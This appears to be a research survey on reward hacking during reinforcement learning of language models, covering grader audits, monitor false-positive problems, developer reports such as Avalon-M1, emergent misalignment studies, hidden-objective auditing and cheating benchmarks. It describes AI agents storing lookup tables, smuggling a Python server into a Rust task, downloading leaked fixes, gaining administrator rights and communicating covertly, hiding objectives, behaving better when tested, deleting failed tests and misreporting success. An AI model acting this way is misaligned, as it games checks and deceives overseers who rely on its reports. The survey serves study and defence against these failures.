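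Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, checking an answer whenever the small reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model from another model family did. Targeted audits produced a win rate of 73.1%, but the share of answers audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%, and the gain per audit was about the same as with random checks. There were 3.7% more answers than expected just below the audit threshold, a possible sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits. However, the difference from random audits could be due to chance. Low-pass audits have a similar gap because they rarely check groups in which most answers pass. Adding some random checks would cover those groups.

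### When the stronger grader is wrong

Li and colleagues assume that their strong verifier is reliable and warn that a policy would learn to exploit any blind spots. If the strong verifier accepts one kind of error and rejects the others, audits discourage the rejected kinds and leave the accepted kind as the easiest way to earn reward.

A strong verifier that wrongly rejects a correct answer can do even more damage under the reflected penalty. When the policy solves a hard problem for the first time, the single correct answer has an advantage of +3.75, which a mistaken rejection changes to −3.75. Low-pass audits check these answers first. The risk is considerable for code, since fewer than half of the programs that failed only the extra tests in Zhang's experiment were clearly wrong.

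The same problem affects monitors that look for signs of cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its monitor's threshold so that it flags 5% of honest answers in a validation set. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of exploits. When 10% of answers are exploits, 36% of the answers it flags are honest. Once training has reduced exploits to 1%, 86% of the flagged answers are honest, so a penalty that helped early on mostly punishes honest answers later. The paper also tests *screening*, which leaves flagged answers out of the update. This avoids pushing the policy away from honest answers, but it also doesn't discourage exploits.

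### Sealed labels for the deployment decision

Using a grader in training also makes its scores weaker evidence about the finished model. Wang and colleagues used separate judges because their trusted grader was "no longer a neutral evaluator" once its scores had entered the reward. Auditing 2% of answers cut the unearned share of the reward gain from 41% to 20% by this grader's scores, but the separate judges' scores showed almost no improvement. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), a monitor used in training ended at its lowest possible score while every run was still exploiting the reward.

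The stored labels are also poor evidence, because they describe answers by earlier policies and the answers in targeted audits are not chosen at random. An exact grader, such as a program that checks arithmetic, can still provide valid evidence if it labels a new random sample from the final policy. If the grader is imperfect, the developer needs both new answers and a different grader.

The remedy is a separate set of labels that nobody uses to train the policy, set the penalty or choose a checkpoint. Before training, the developer sets aside prompts and commits to the graders, their instructions and a sampling rule. After training, the final policy answers those prompts, and the graders label a random sample of the answers that the verifier accepted, plus some that it rejected. People or an exact computation should do the grading where possible, because Kohli found that language models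 from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

Bounding the error share at 1% would take 299 error-free labels. This is a modest addition, about 22% of the labels used in an average low-pass run on LeetCode, although expert labels would cost more than running a test suite.

If the developer uses the sealed results to choose the best of 20 checkpoints, the same bound requires 597 error-free labels for the chosen checkpoint. If the final policy fails and the developer uses its errors to repair the verifier, those labels become training data, and the developer needs a new sealed set for the next decision.

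## What developers report from large training runs

Most of the training experiments so far used small policies and graders whose faults the researchers already knew. Developers of large models train on many kinds of task at once and have to find the faults themselves. In 2026, three developers published accounts of how they found them.

The most detailed account is *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), from the company General Reasoning. It describes training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation, in which a chief agent hires up to eight specialists and all of them share one reward. Training used about 2.2 million tasks across 147 *environments*, each a collection of tasks with its own tools and grader. The team audited the environments before training but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

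### The Avalon-M1 audits

Every one to three days, the team extracted a record of each recent session, including every tool result, reward and error. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions and made four kinds of check:

1. Rules that every session should satisfy. For example, a session should not have two final results.
2. The share of sessions lost to crashes in the environment or the surrounding infrastructure.
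3. Signs of known shortcuts, such as commands that read the grader's files or download code from hosting sites.
4. Suspicious scores. If many sessions end with exactly the same score, a constant answer may be earning it. The team also rebuilt the work from the three best sessions in each environment and examined what it did.

The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. These checks concentrate on suspicious sessions, so they are good at finding defects but cannot estimate the overall error rate, which requires a random sample.

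The table counts the repositories in which the team fixed each kind of defect at least once. Many repositories had several kinds.

| Defect | Example | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference answers | Feedback lists the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Lost sessions | The server stalls or runs out of memory | 49 |
| Repeat submissions | The grader scores a second submission | 48 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | No answer can pass the tests | 34 |
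| Early endings | Input that the grader cannot score ends the session | 24 |
| Conflicts between agents | Two agents use the same file or grader at once | 24 |
| Blocked work or hidden results | A new safeguard rejects an honest program | 23 |
| Rewards for constant answers | Always answering "error" earns much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program "written from scratch" runs an existing one | 15 |
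| Recoverable solutions | The published fix remains in the version history | 14 |
| Badly designed rewards | The reward grows with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Failures of language-model judges | The judge returns no verdict | 11 |
| Faulty task lists | Some prompts are empty | 3 |
| Lookup tables | A program stores the answers to public tests | 2 |

Many of these defects don't involve cheating but can still distort training. Zarov and colleagues warn that when an environment scores a crash as zero instead of reporting it, the false zeros tend to correlate with particular behaviour. For example, if long sessions run out of memory more often, training will discourage them even when the work is good.

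### A lookup table and a disguised Python server

In one environment, agents had to write a compiler for the programming language C. They could see the test programs and run gcc, an existing C compiler that other steps in the environment required. To catch memorised answers, the grader tested each submission on copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing.

One agent ran gcc on the test programs and stored the results in a table. It looked up each program by a fingerprint that ignored names, comments and spacing, so the table matched all 518 altered programs. This submission scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. The team then made changes that affect the fingerprint, such as adding redundant parentheses, and the table failed on 98.6% of the programs. Zarov and colleagues say the complete fix is to generate new programs for every build, since a table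 can't hold results for programs the agent has never seen.

In another environment, the task was to write a version of Redis, a widely used database, in the Rust programming language. One submission was a Rust program that started a server written in Python. A restricted sandbox should have prevented this, but the isolation tool had never worked. Each time it failed to start, the grader silently ran the submission with full access to the file system, which still contained a copy of Python.

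The team concluded that restricting a program while it runs does not show who wrote its code. It now checks Rust submissions when it builds them and rejects any that can launch other programs or link to unapproved code. Other languages need their own checks. In one Go task, the submitted text parser was an existing library copied under a new name.

Submissions that gave the same answer every time could also outscore honest ones. In a graphics task, failure was the correct result in 93% of the visible test cases for one function. The three best submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of those scores came from making the function fail every time. The best honest submission scored 0.37. For tasks that ask a program to separate valid inputs from invalid ones, the team now calculates the reward by applying J to the submitted program's verdicts. A program that calls every input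 invalid has a false acceptance rate of 0 and a false rejection rate of 1, so J is 1 − 0 − 1, or zero.

### When agents find another route

When developers removed one source of leaked solutions, agents often found another. The repositories in OpenSWE, a set of software repair tasks, originally contained later versions of the code, including the published fixes. After the team removed this history, agents downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

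The team wrote rules for which sites, paths and types of request each task could use, because blocking the network entirely would have broken tasks that need to install software. Even approved sources of software packages needed restrictions, because some also supply later versions of the code the agent is supposed to repair.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes similar cases elsewhere. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried other commands to get around the block. At OpenAI, models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months. They first used it to exchange messages and later had administrator rights. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It removed the rights, patched the flaws and continued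 training, but within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.

### Screening at Xiaomi and Reflection AI

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe more elaborate screening before training. The table compares their main measures for coding tasks with Avalon-M1's.

| Measure | Avalon-M1 | MiMo-V2.6 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
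| Isolation | Keeps reference answers outside the sandbox and adds hidden tests only for grading | Restricts each container's network access | Grades submitted patches in a separate environment |
| Leaked solutions | Removes later version history | Removes later history, build logs and cached solutions | Removes later history and leftover files |
| Screening before training | Audits the environments | Repairs them until an attacking agent finds no exploit | Discards tasks that fail checks by judges and agents |
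| Review during training | Audits session records and repairs environments | Audits sessions and gives confirmed hacks zero | Has a judge review passing patches and gives hacks zero |

Xiaomi had an agent attempt each coding task four times. A second agent worked out what a correct solution required, judged the four attempts, and compared its judgements with the rewards. A disagreement could mean the tests were too weak or too strict. If a task had a reference solution, Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times to exclude those with unstable results.

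A separate "hack agent" then searched the environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses, and found many that Xiaomi's cleanup had missed. The agent found more after each round of repairs, and Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

The policy still found exploits during training. Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of answers throughout the run. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 answers each, so 2% of a full step would be about 500 answers. The 2% figure includes only hacks that the grader recognised. Xiaomi says an answer gets zero reward when evidence confirms that it relied on an outside or leaked solution, so the count may leave out answers that exploited weak tests in other ways.

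The tasks Xiaomi released publicly also had a leak. Zarov and colleagues found that 519 of 2,698 tasks in the MiMo coding environment (19%) still had the finished implementation on the main branch of the repository. Xiaomi may have trained on different versions, because its own procedure should have removed later code.

Reflection AI began with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. For software tasks, one agent looked for correct solutions that the tests would reject, and another looked for wrong solutions that the tests would accept. The second agent had to list the task's requirements before it saw the hidden tests, and its exploits could use only information available to the policy. Its results are therefore more relevant to training than those from some of Rajan's audits of public coding tasks, in which the attacker could see the reference solution.

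Reflection AI screened its command-line tasks by giving an adversarial agent a list of known hacks and discarding every task on which the agent earned full reward for wrong or incomplete work. The company also removed tasks when new hacks appeared in training, which means some defects had passed the screening.

Reflection AI also had to repair its mathematics grader. It started with the Math-Verify library, which earlier tests had shown to reject many correct answers. The company added support for missing formats, such as "sqrt(13)", and fixed a parsing fault that had made the library accept wrong answers. Some questions also left the required precision unclear. If the reference answer was 3.5 m/s, a judge might accept 3.51 m/s on one attempt and reject it on another. Reflection AI rewrote these questions to specify the precision, units and physical constants.

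Both companies give a confirmed hack zero reward, the same as an honest failure. In small experiments by Li and colleagues, this did not always stop the exploits. Neither company's account shows whether the same is true at a much larger scale.

### What the counts leave unmeasured

The 305 fixes to Avalon-M1's environments don't show how many grading errors occurred, because one fix might affect a single task or every task in an environment. Likewise, how much undeserved reward came from the 60 repositories with leaked reference answers depends on how often agents noticed and used the leaks.

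It is also unclear how many defects the audits missed. A developer could estimate this by planting known faults in some environments and counting how many the auditors find, much as Abrich did when testing agent benchmarks. The estimate would apply only to faults like the planted ones, but it would be more informative than a count of the defects the audits found.

Developers have also published little about how much each repair improved the policy. Xiaomi compared two coding runs of its smaller model, one with a grader that examines all the answers to a prompt together and one without it. Separate audits found that policies trained without the grader increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and changed settings to suit the evaluation, while policies trained with it wrote smaller and more precise patches. But the grader gave hacks zero reward and also favoured better solutions among the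 passing ones, so the comparison does not show how much each of these contributed.

*System cards*, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, contain related evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses *verbalized metagaming*, in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI updated the card to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a review of reward hacking and training data, with a section on monitoring behaviour during training.

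Digital Applied (2026) reports second-hand that Anthropic found hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of Claude Fable 5's training episodes in coding environments where grader hacking was a high risk. This figure measures the policy's behaviour in environments chosen for their risk, not the graders' error rates, since a policy can be aware of a sound grader as well as a faulty one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the broader claim that training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. This claim needs evidence about the model as well as the graders. Anthropic says elsewhere that improvements to its environments and rewards, along with new safety training and data, have made its models better aligned. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear how much the repairs to graders contributed.

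### Effects beyond the graded task

Defects in coding graders matter more if their effects spread beyond code. The main evidence that they can comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. *Emergent misalignment* is harmful behaviour that appears outside the area in which the model was trained.

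The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through extra training on synthetic documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments where the cheating worked, and tested it in unrelated situations. Rogero reports that learning to cheat sharply increased deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research.

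Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a safety test based only on chat could have missed it. *Inoculation prompting* was more successful. This involves telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following instructions rather than defying them. Rogero notes that researchers do not fully understand why this works and have found gaps in it. The method also leaves the faulty grader in place, and Anthropic recommends using it alongside other defences.

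Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models in March 2026 (Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on hard programming problems and made three hacks possible, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests could run. For comparison, they trained models the same way with the hacks disabled.

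In one version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most training settings. In the other version, the models learned about the hacks from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and the prompts did not mention them. Only the two Olmo models learned to hack in this version. The table shows their rates of misaligned behaviour on four tests, with two runs per model.

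| Model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | Questions from an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 65.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 39.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 25.0% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 15.0% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The published overall score for the first run is 12.8%, which is the sum of these four rates divided by six. Golechha and colleagues dropped two of Anthropic's six tests because those two did not suit open models, but the score appears to include both as zeros. The average of the four remaining tests is about 19%. Most of the total comes from the test about framing a colleague.

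The increase was statistically significant for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model compared with training without hacks. It was less clear for the smaller model, because the comparison model also became somewhat more misaligned. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised the overall misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own study.

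Learning to hack did not always make a model more misaligned on these tests. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, all four models learned to hack, but the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, became significantly less misaligned by their measure. Inoculation prompting also gave unclear results. In six runs with the smaller Olmo model, the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor occurred with inoculation prompts.

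Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons why the effect was weaker than in Anthropic's study. Three hacks are easy to memorise, so a model may learn them without acquiring a general habit of cheating. Open models may also associate reward hacking less strongly with wrongdoing. The researchers have not yet tested these explanations.

They also noticed that when training penalised drift from a reference model, some policies wrote as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack, which is a problem for monitors that read a model's reasoning. The researchers saw this in only a few comparisons and do not claim that the penalty caused it. If it did, the penalty, which is meant to keep training stable, could also make hacking harder to detect.

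Anthropic's study and the replication both support the claim that reward hacking in coding can affect other behaviour. Neither can be used to estimate how often accidental defects have this effect, because the researchers told the models about the hacks and trained them in environments where the hacks worked. The Avalon-M1 run had many accidental defects, and in two of three safety scenarios its agents reported to humans less often as training progressed. However, Zarov and colleagues suspect that this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they did not test this explanation.

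An accidental defect spread between models at OpenAI, although the behaviour was harmless. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. It gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models trained with it mentioned them more often. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of those answers, and the new models also mentioned the creatures more often.

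## Tests of the finished model for what its reward taught it

A tendency to please the grader is much harder to notice than the goblins, which turned up in ordinary answers. Like the game agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin, a model with this tendency can earn full reward from an error-free verifier. Its behaviour goes wrong only when no one is grading, or when the grader rewards something the user does not want, so researchers have to test the model itself in those situations.

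### Anthropic's auditing game

In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it had learned reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. They then tested whether auditors could find this tendency without being told about it.

The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, preferring an unusual style of variable name in Python, and penalising advice to see a doctor. They first trained the model on synthetic documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, that described all 52 biases as real. This alone hardly changed the model's behaviour. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases and left the other five out of this training.

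After this second stage, the model exploited the five held-back biases more often too. The simulated reward model had neither rewarded nor penalised these biases, so even a complete list of the errors it rewarded would not have predicted this change. The model also picked up new biases from its prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, including one reporting that reward models overrate blocks of code. When asked about another article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a needless code block.

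Finally, the researchers trained the model to hide its objective. One of the 47 biases was that reward models give very low scores to any admission that reward-model errors affect a model's behaviour, and the training included questions designed to get the model to admit this.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had access to the model and its training data, much as a developer's own auditors would, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send prompts through an API, as customers do, and failed to identify it. The successful teams all found the small set of documents about reward-model biases. Some got leads from interrogation attacks on the model. Others used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, to find the training texts that activated suspicious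 features. The fastest team used this tool, although Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search for similar texts could have replaced it.

The game was unrealistically easy in one respect, because the training data described the biases. In an ordinary run, a model would pick up such biases from millions of rewards, with no document for an auditor to find. Deliberately training the model in concealment made the game harder than an ordinary audit might be. The results also can't rank the methods, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

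Prompting alone revealed some information about the biases when the prompts avoided the assistant role. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the original rates for two such methods. The model revealed such information in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person text about the assistant. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the first method, or 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer.

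Neither method worked on the replication, which used the open model Llama 3.3 70B. After the model was trained in concealment, both success rates fell to nearly zero, as did confessions under automated questioning. One internal feature was active when the model exploited its biases, but that feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers, who knew what they were looking for, are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

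### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

Anthropic had planted the objective in its model. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces a similar one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences.

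A simple prompt can sometimes expose what a model's reward taught it. When a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, and stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, the checkpoint answered 4. But models can recognise such prompts as tests. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that the graders would reward it.

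The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader, using the same kind of synthetic documents as in the auditing game. The test has four steps.

1. A language model writes two matched sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses the preferences.
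2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, about 9,200 documents per copy.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, with no mention of either preference.
4. The researchers subtract the rate of comprehensions in the copy whose documents had users preferring them from the rate in the copy whose documents had the grader rewarding them. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

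An earlier version of the test failed because it described only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and started writing them. Putting two parties in direct conflict rules out the explanation that a model is following one party's preference to please the other.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party the model had been trained to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

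The main experiment used checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during training. The gaps between the other parties changed little or not at all, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everything it read.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it cannot finish the task without that tool. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

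| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The paper uses odds because percentages that start near 0 or 100 cannot move far. Under the first set of documents, the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high, and the late checkpoint's were about 68 times as high.

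The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The large change came from documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. These made the model much more honest, but the honesty depended on a claim about grading. Safety training could produce good test results in the same way, and they might not last once the model had evidence that nobody was checking.

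OpenAI's released o3 had safety training that these checkpoints lacked, so the figures do not describe the released model. They come from a single run, mostly on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that the two parties' documents differed in some other way that influenced the model.

In December 2026, the forum contributor vigji tried to replicate the effect in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find it. vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The result seems at odds with the train puzzles, where Olmo 3 models sometimes listed names instead of finding a rule. However, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, that a model can learn a trick, such as marking difficult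 tests to be skipped, without reasoning about the grader.

Both results could be right. OpenAI may have trained o3 much more intensively, or on tasks where information about the grader was more useful, or the documents may have had less effect on Olmo. The replication was a course project on one model family, so it is a reason not to generalise from o3, but it does not refute the o3 result. Its code and outputs are public, so it is easier to check than the o3 experiment.

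### Environments with planted loopholes

These studies measure a disposition rather than how often a model cheats. To count cheating, researchers plant a loophole in a task and record whether the model uses it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed verifier, and the set also has one secure verifier. If an answer passes the flawed verifier but fails the secure one, the model has got past the flawed verifier without solving the problem. The easiest exploit is to include a particular string in a comment. In a harder one, the submitted code alters its own inputs, which the verifier then uses to compute the expected output.

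*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable loopholes to an existing set of command-line tasks. It also tests whether a prompt warning against one exploit prevents others that the prompt does not mention.

Automatic recording avoids disputes over whether the model cheated, but it catches only the planted exploits, so an agent that finds a different flaw may be counted as honest. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three broader ways of detecting cheating on programming problems: hidden tests, checks for edited test files, and a language-model judge. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Less clear cases are harder to judge, as the disagreements over wrong patches showed.

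Published exploit rates vary widely by task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or reading the answer from nearby metadata, and found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9%. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit it when asked, so asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking its work.

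### Current cheating rates

In early December 2026, news sites reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less than their competitors. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of published safety results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Its reward-hacking benchmark scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. The table combines scores from Gray Swan's pages with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

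| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

"Cheating" here includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries in pursuit of the goal. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

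The gap between 1% and 60% is too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. A model that averages 4.1% over 25 scenarios might cheat occasionally in all of them, or every time in one and almost never in the others. A developer choosing a model for a particular job would want to know which. Even if a model cheated in none of the 25 scenarios, and they were a random sample of real tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks that lead it to cheat would be about 11%.

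*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports preliminary results from another benchmark, a set of *honeypots*, which are tasks with a tempting planted loophole. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two Claude models tie on Gray Swan's benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating was concentrated in two environments, with a rate close to zero in almost all the others.

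### What a low rate could mean

A model may have a low rate of reward hacking because it behaves better, because it recognises tests and behaves well in them, or because it has learned to avoid the familiar kinds of loophole that benchmarks contain. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on those items but not on similar ones.

Fable 5.2 shows signs of both alternatives. When peralice added one line to a honeypot describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had an unplanned flaw. Asked to speed up a program, it moved work outside the part that the grader timed and tuned its code to the evaluation cases. peralice calls these results very tentative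 because they come from a couple of days' work.

The added line also doesn't isolate the effect of awareness of being tested. Telling the model that the environment measures behaviour hints that behaviour matters more than the score, so the model may have read the line as an instruction. A better experiment would include a control line that asks for honest work without mentioning a test.

Other evidence suggests that awareness of testing is growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card for the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a judge using readings of the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how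 the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

*tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two Olmo models that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The one with more training mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. So RLVR may have affected how Olmo responds to tests, even though vigji found no increase in reward-seeking.

Each explanation of a low rate predicts something different, so experiments could help tell them apart.

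| Comparison | Better conduct | Recognises tests | Avoids familiar loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task with and without signs of a test | Low in both | Higher without the signs | Low in both |
| Familiar and new kinds of flaw, in tasks that look equally like tests | Low in both | Low in both | Higher with new flaws |
| Benchmark tasks and real use | Low in both | Higher in real use | Higher where flaws are new |

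For a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, adding a line about a benchmark would reveal nothing, because a rate of 0.8% can hardly fall any further. Researchers would instead have to remove the signs of a test or suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic did something similar during training, suppressing Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

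A low rate of cheating could also mean that the model never noticed the loopholes. Telling it to look for them, as the researchers who attacked test suites did, would show whether it could have cheated. Even if the model really does behave well, that would not show that the verifiers used in training were sound, since later safety training may have suppressed bad habits the model learned from them.

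Records of real use avoid most of the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe evasion of a monitor, and about 2% contained severe misreporting of success. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the conversion was complete. These rates cannot be compared with Gray Swan's, because the models, tasks and definitions of misconduct differ. A fair comparison would need the same model and the same definition of cheating in both settings. It would also need session logs, which mostly belong to developers and their customers.

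## Uses graded by rubrics or by users' ratings

Rewards for answers about symptoms, leases or refunds come from rubrics or users' ratings. These answers have no tests that an auditor could rerun, as they could with a coding agent's session logs.

### From a checklist to a reward

Suppose a pregnant woman asks whether her mild anaemia matters. A rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care if she becomes breathless at rest, 3 for naming at least three symptoms of anaemia and 2 for explaining why blood thins in pregnancy. It might also deduct 4 points for telling her to stop taking prescribed iron. The reward is the points earned out of 10.

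| Answer | Reward with correct verdicts | Reward if the judge counts two symptoms as three |
|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent care, explains the thinning, names two symptoms | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Meets all three criteria, but adds that tea helps the body absorb iron (it does the opposite) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Names three symptoms and explains the thinning, but omits urgent care | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A more accurate judge would fix the first answer's reward but not the second's, because no criterion covers the false claim about tea. The third answer shows a weakness of weighted sums described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026): an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Grouping criteria that must all hold would prevent this.

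Some studies also add points for each fault avoided and divide the score by the total of all the weights. This changes the rewards but not GRPO's advantages, because both versions of the reward are increasing linear functions of the points earned.

### When the judge credits missing content

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judge errors and rubric omissions separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b, and did the same with science prompts. Three frontier models not used in training graded the answers with the same rubrics.

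Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92.1%. The paper reports false positives and false negatives as shares of all criteria, rather than as shares of the unmet and met criteria respectively. The panel's scores suggest that the untrained model met about 30% of the criteria. If so, J was about 0.6 for the weak judge and 0.8 for the strong one, and random errors at those levels would only slow learning.

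Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, weighted by points, of the criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak medical judge.

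Part of the rise may come from how the share is measured. Once real improvement stops, few new credits are deserved, so the share of wrong credits grows even if their number does not. But the panel's scores also fell in the weak medical run, from a peak of 0.379 at step 250 to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's reward was highest near the end.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. The model trained with the weak judge scored 0.214 before training, 0.293 at step 200 and 0.277 at step 450. The paper describes this as losing 25% of the earlier gain, but its published scores give 19%. The run with the strong judge ended at 0.316. By this measure, the weak judge still improved the model, but much less than the strong one.

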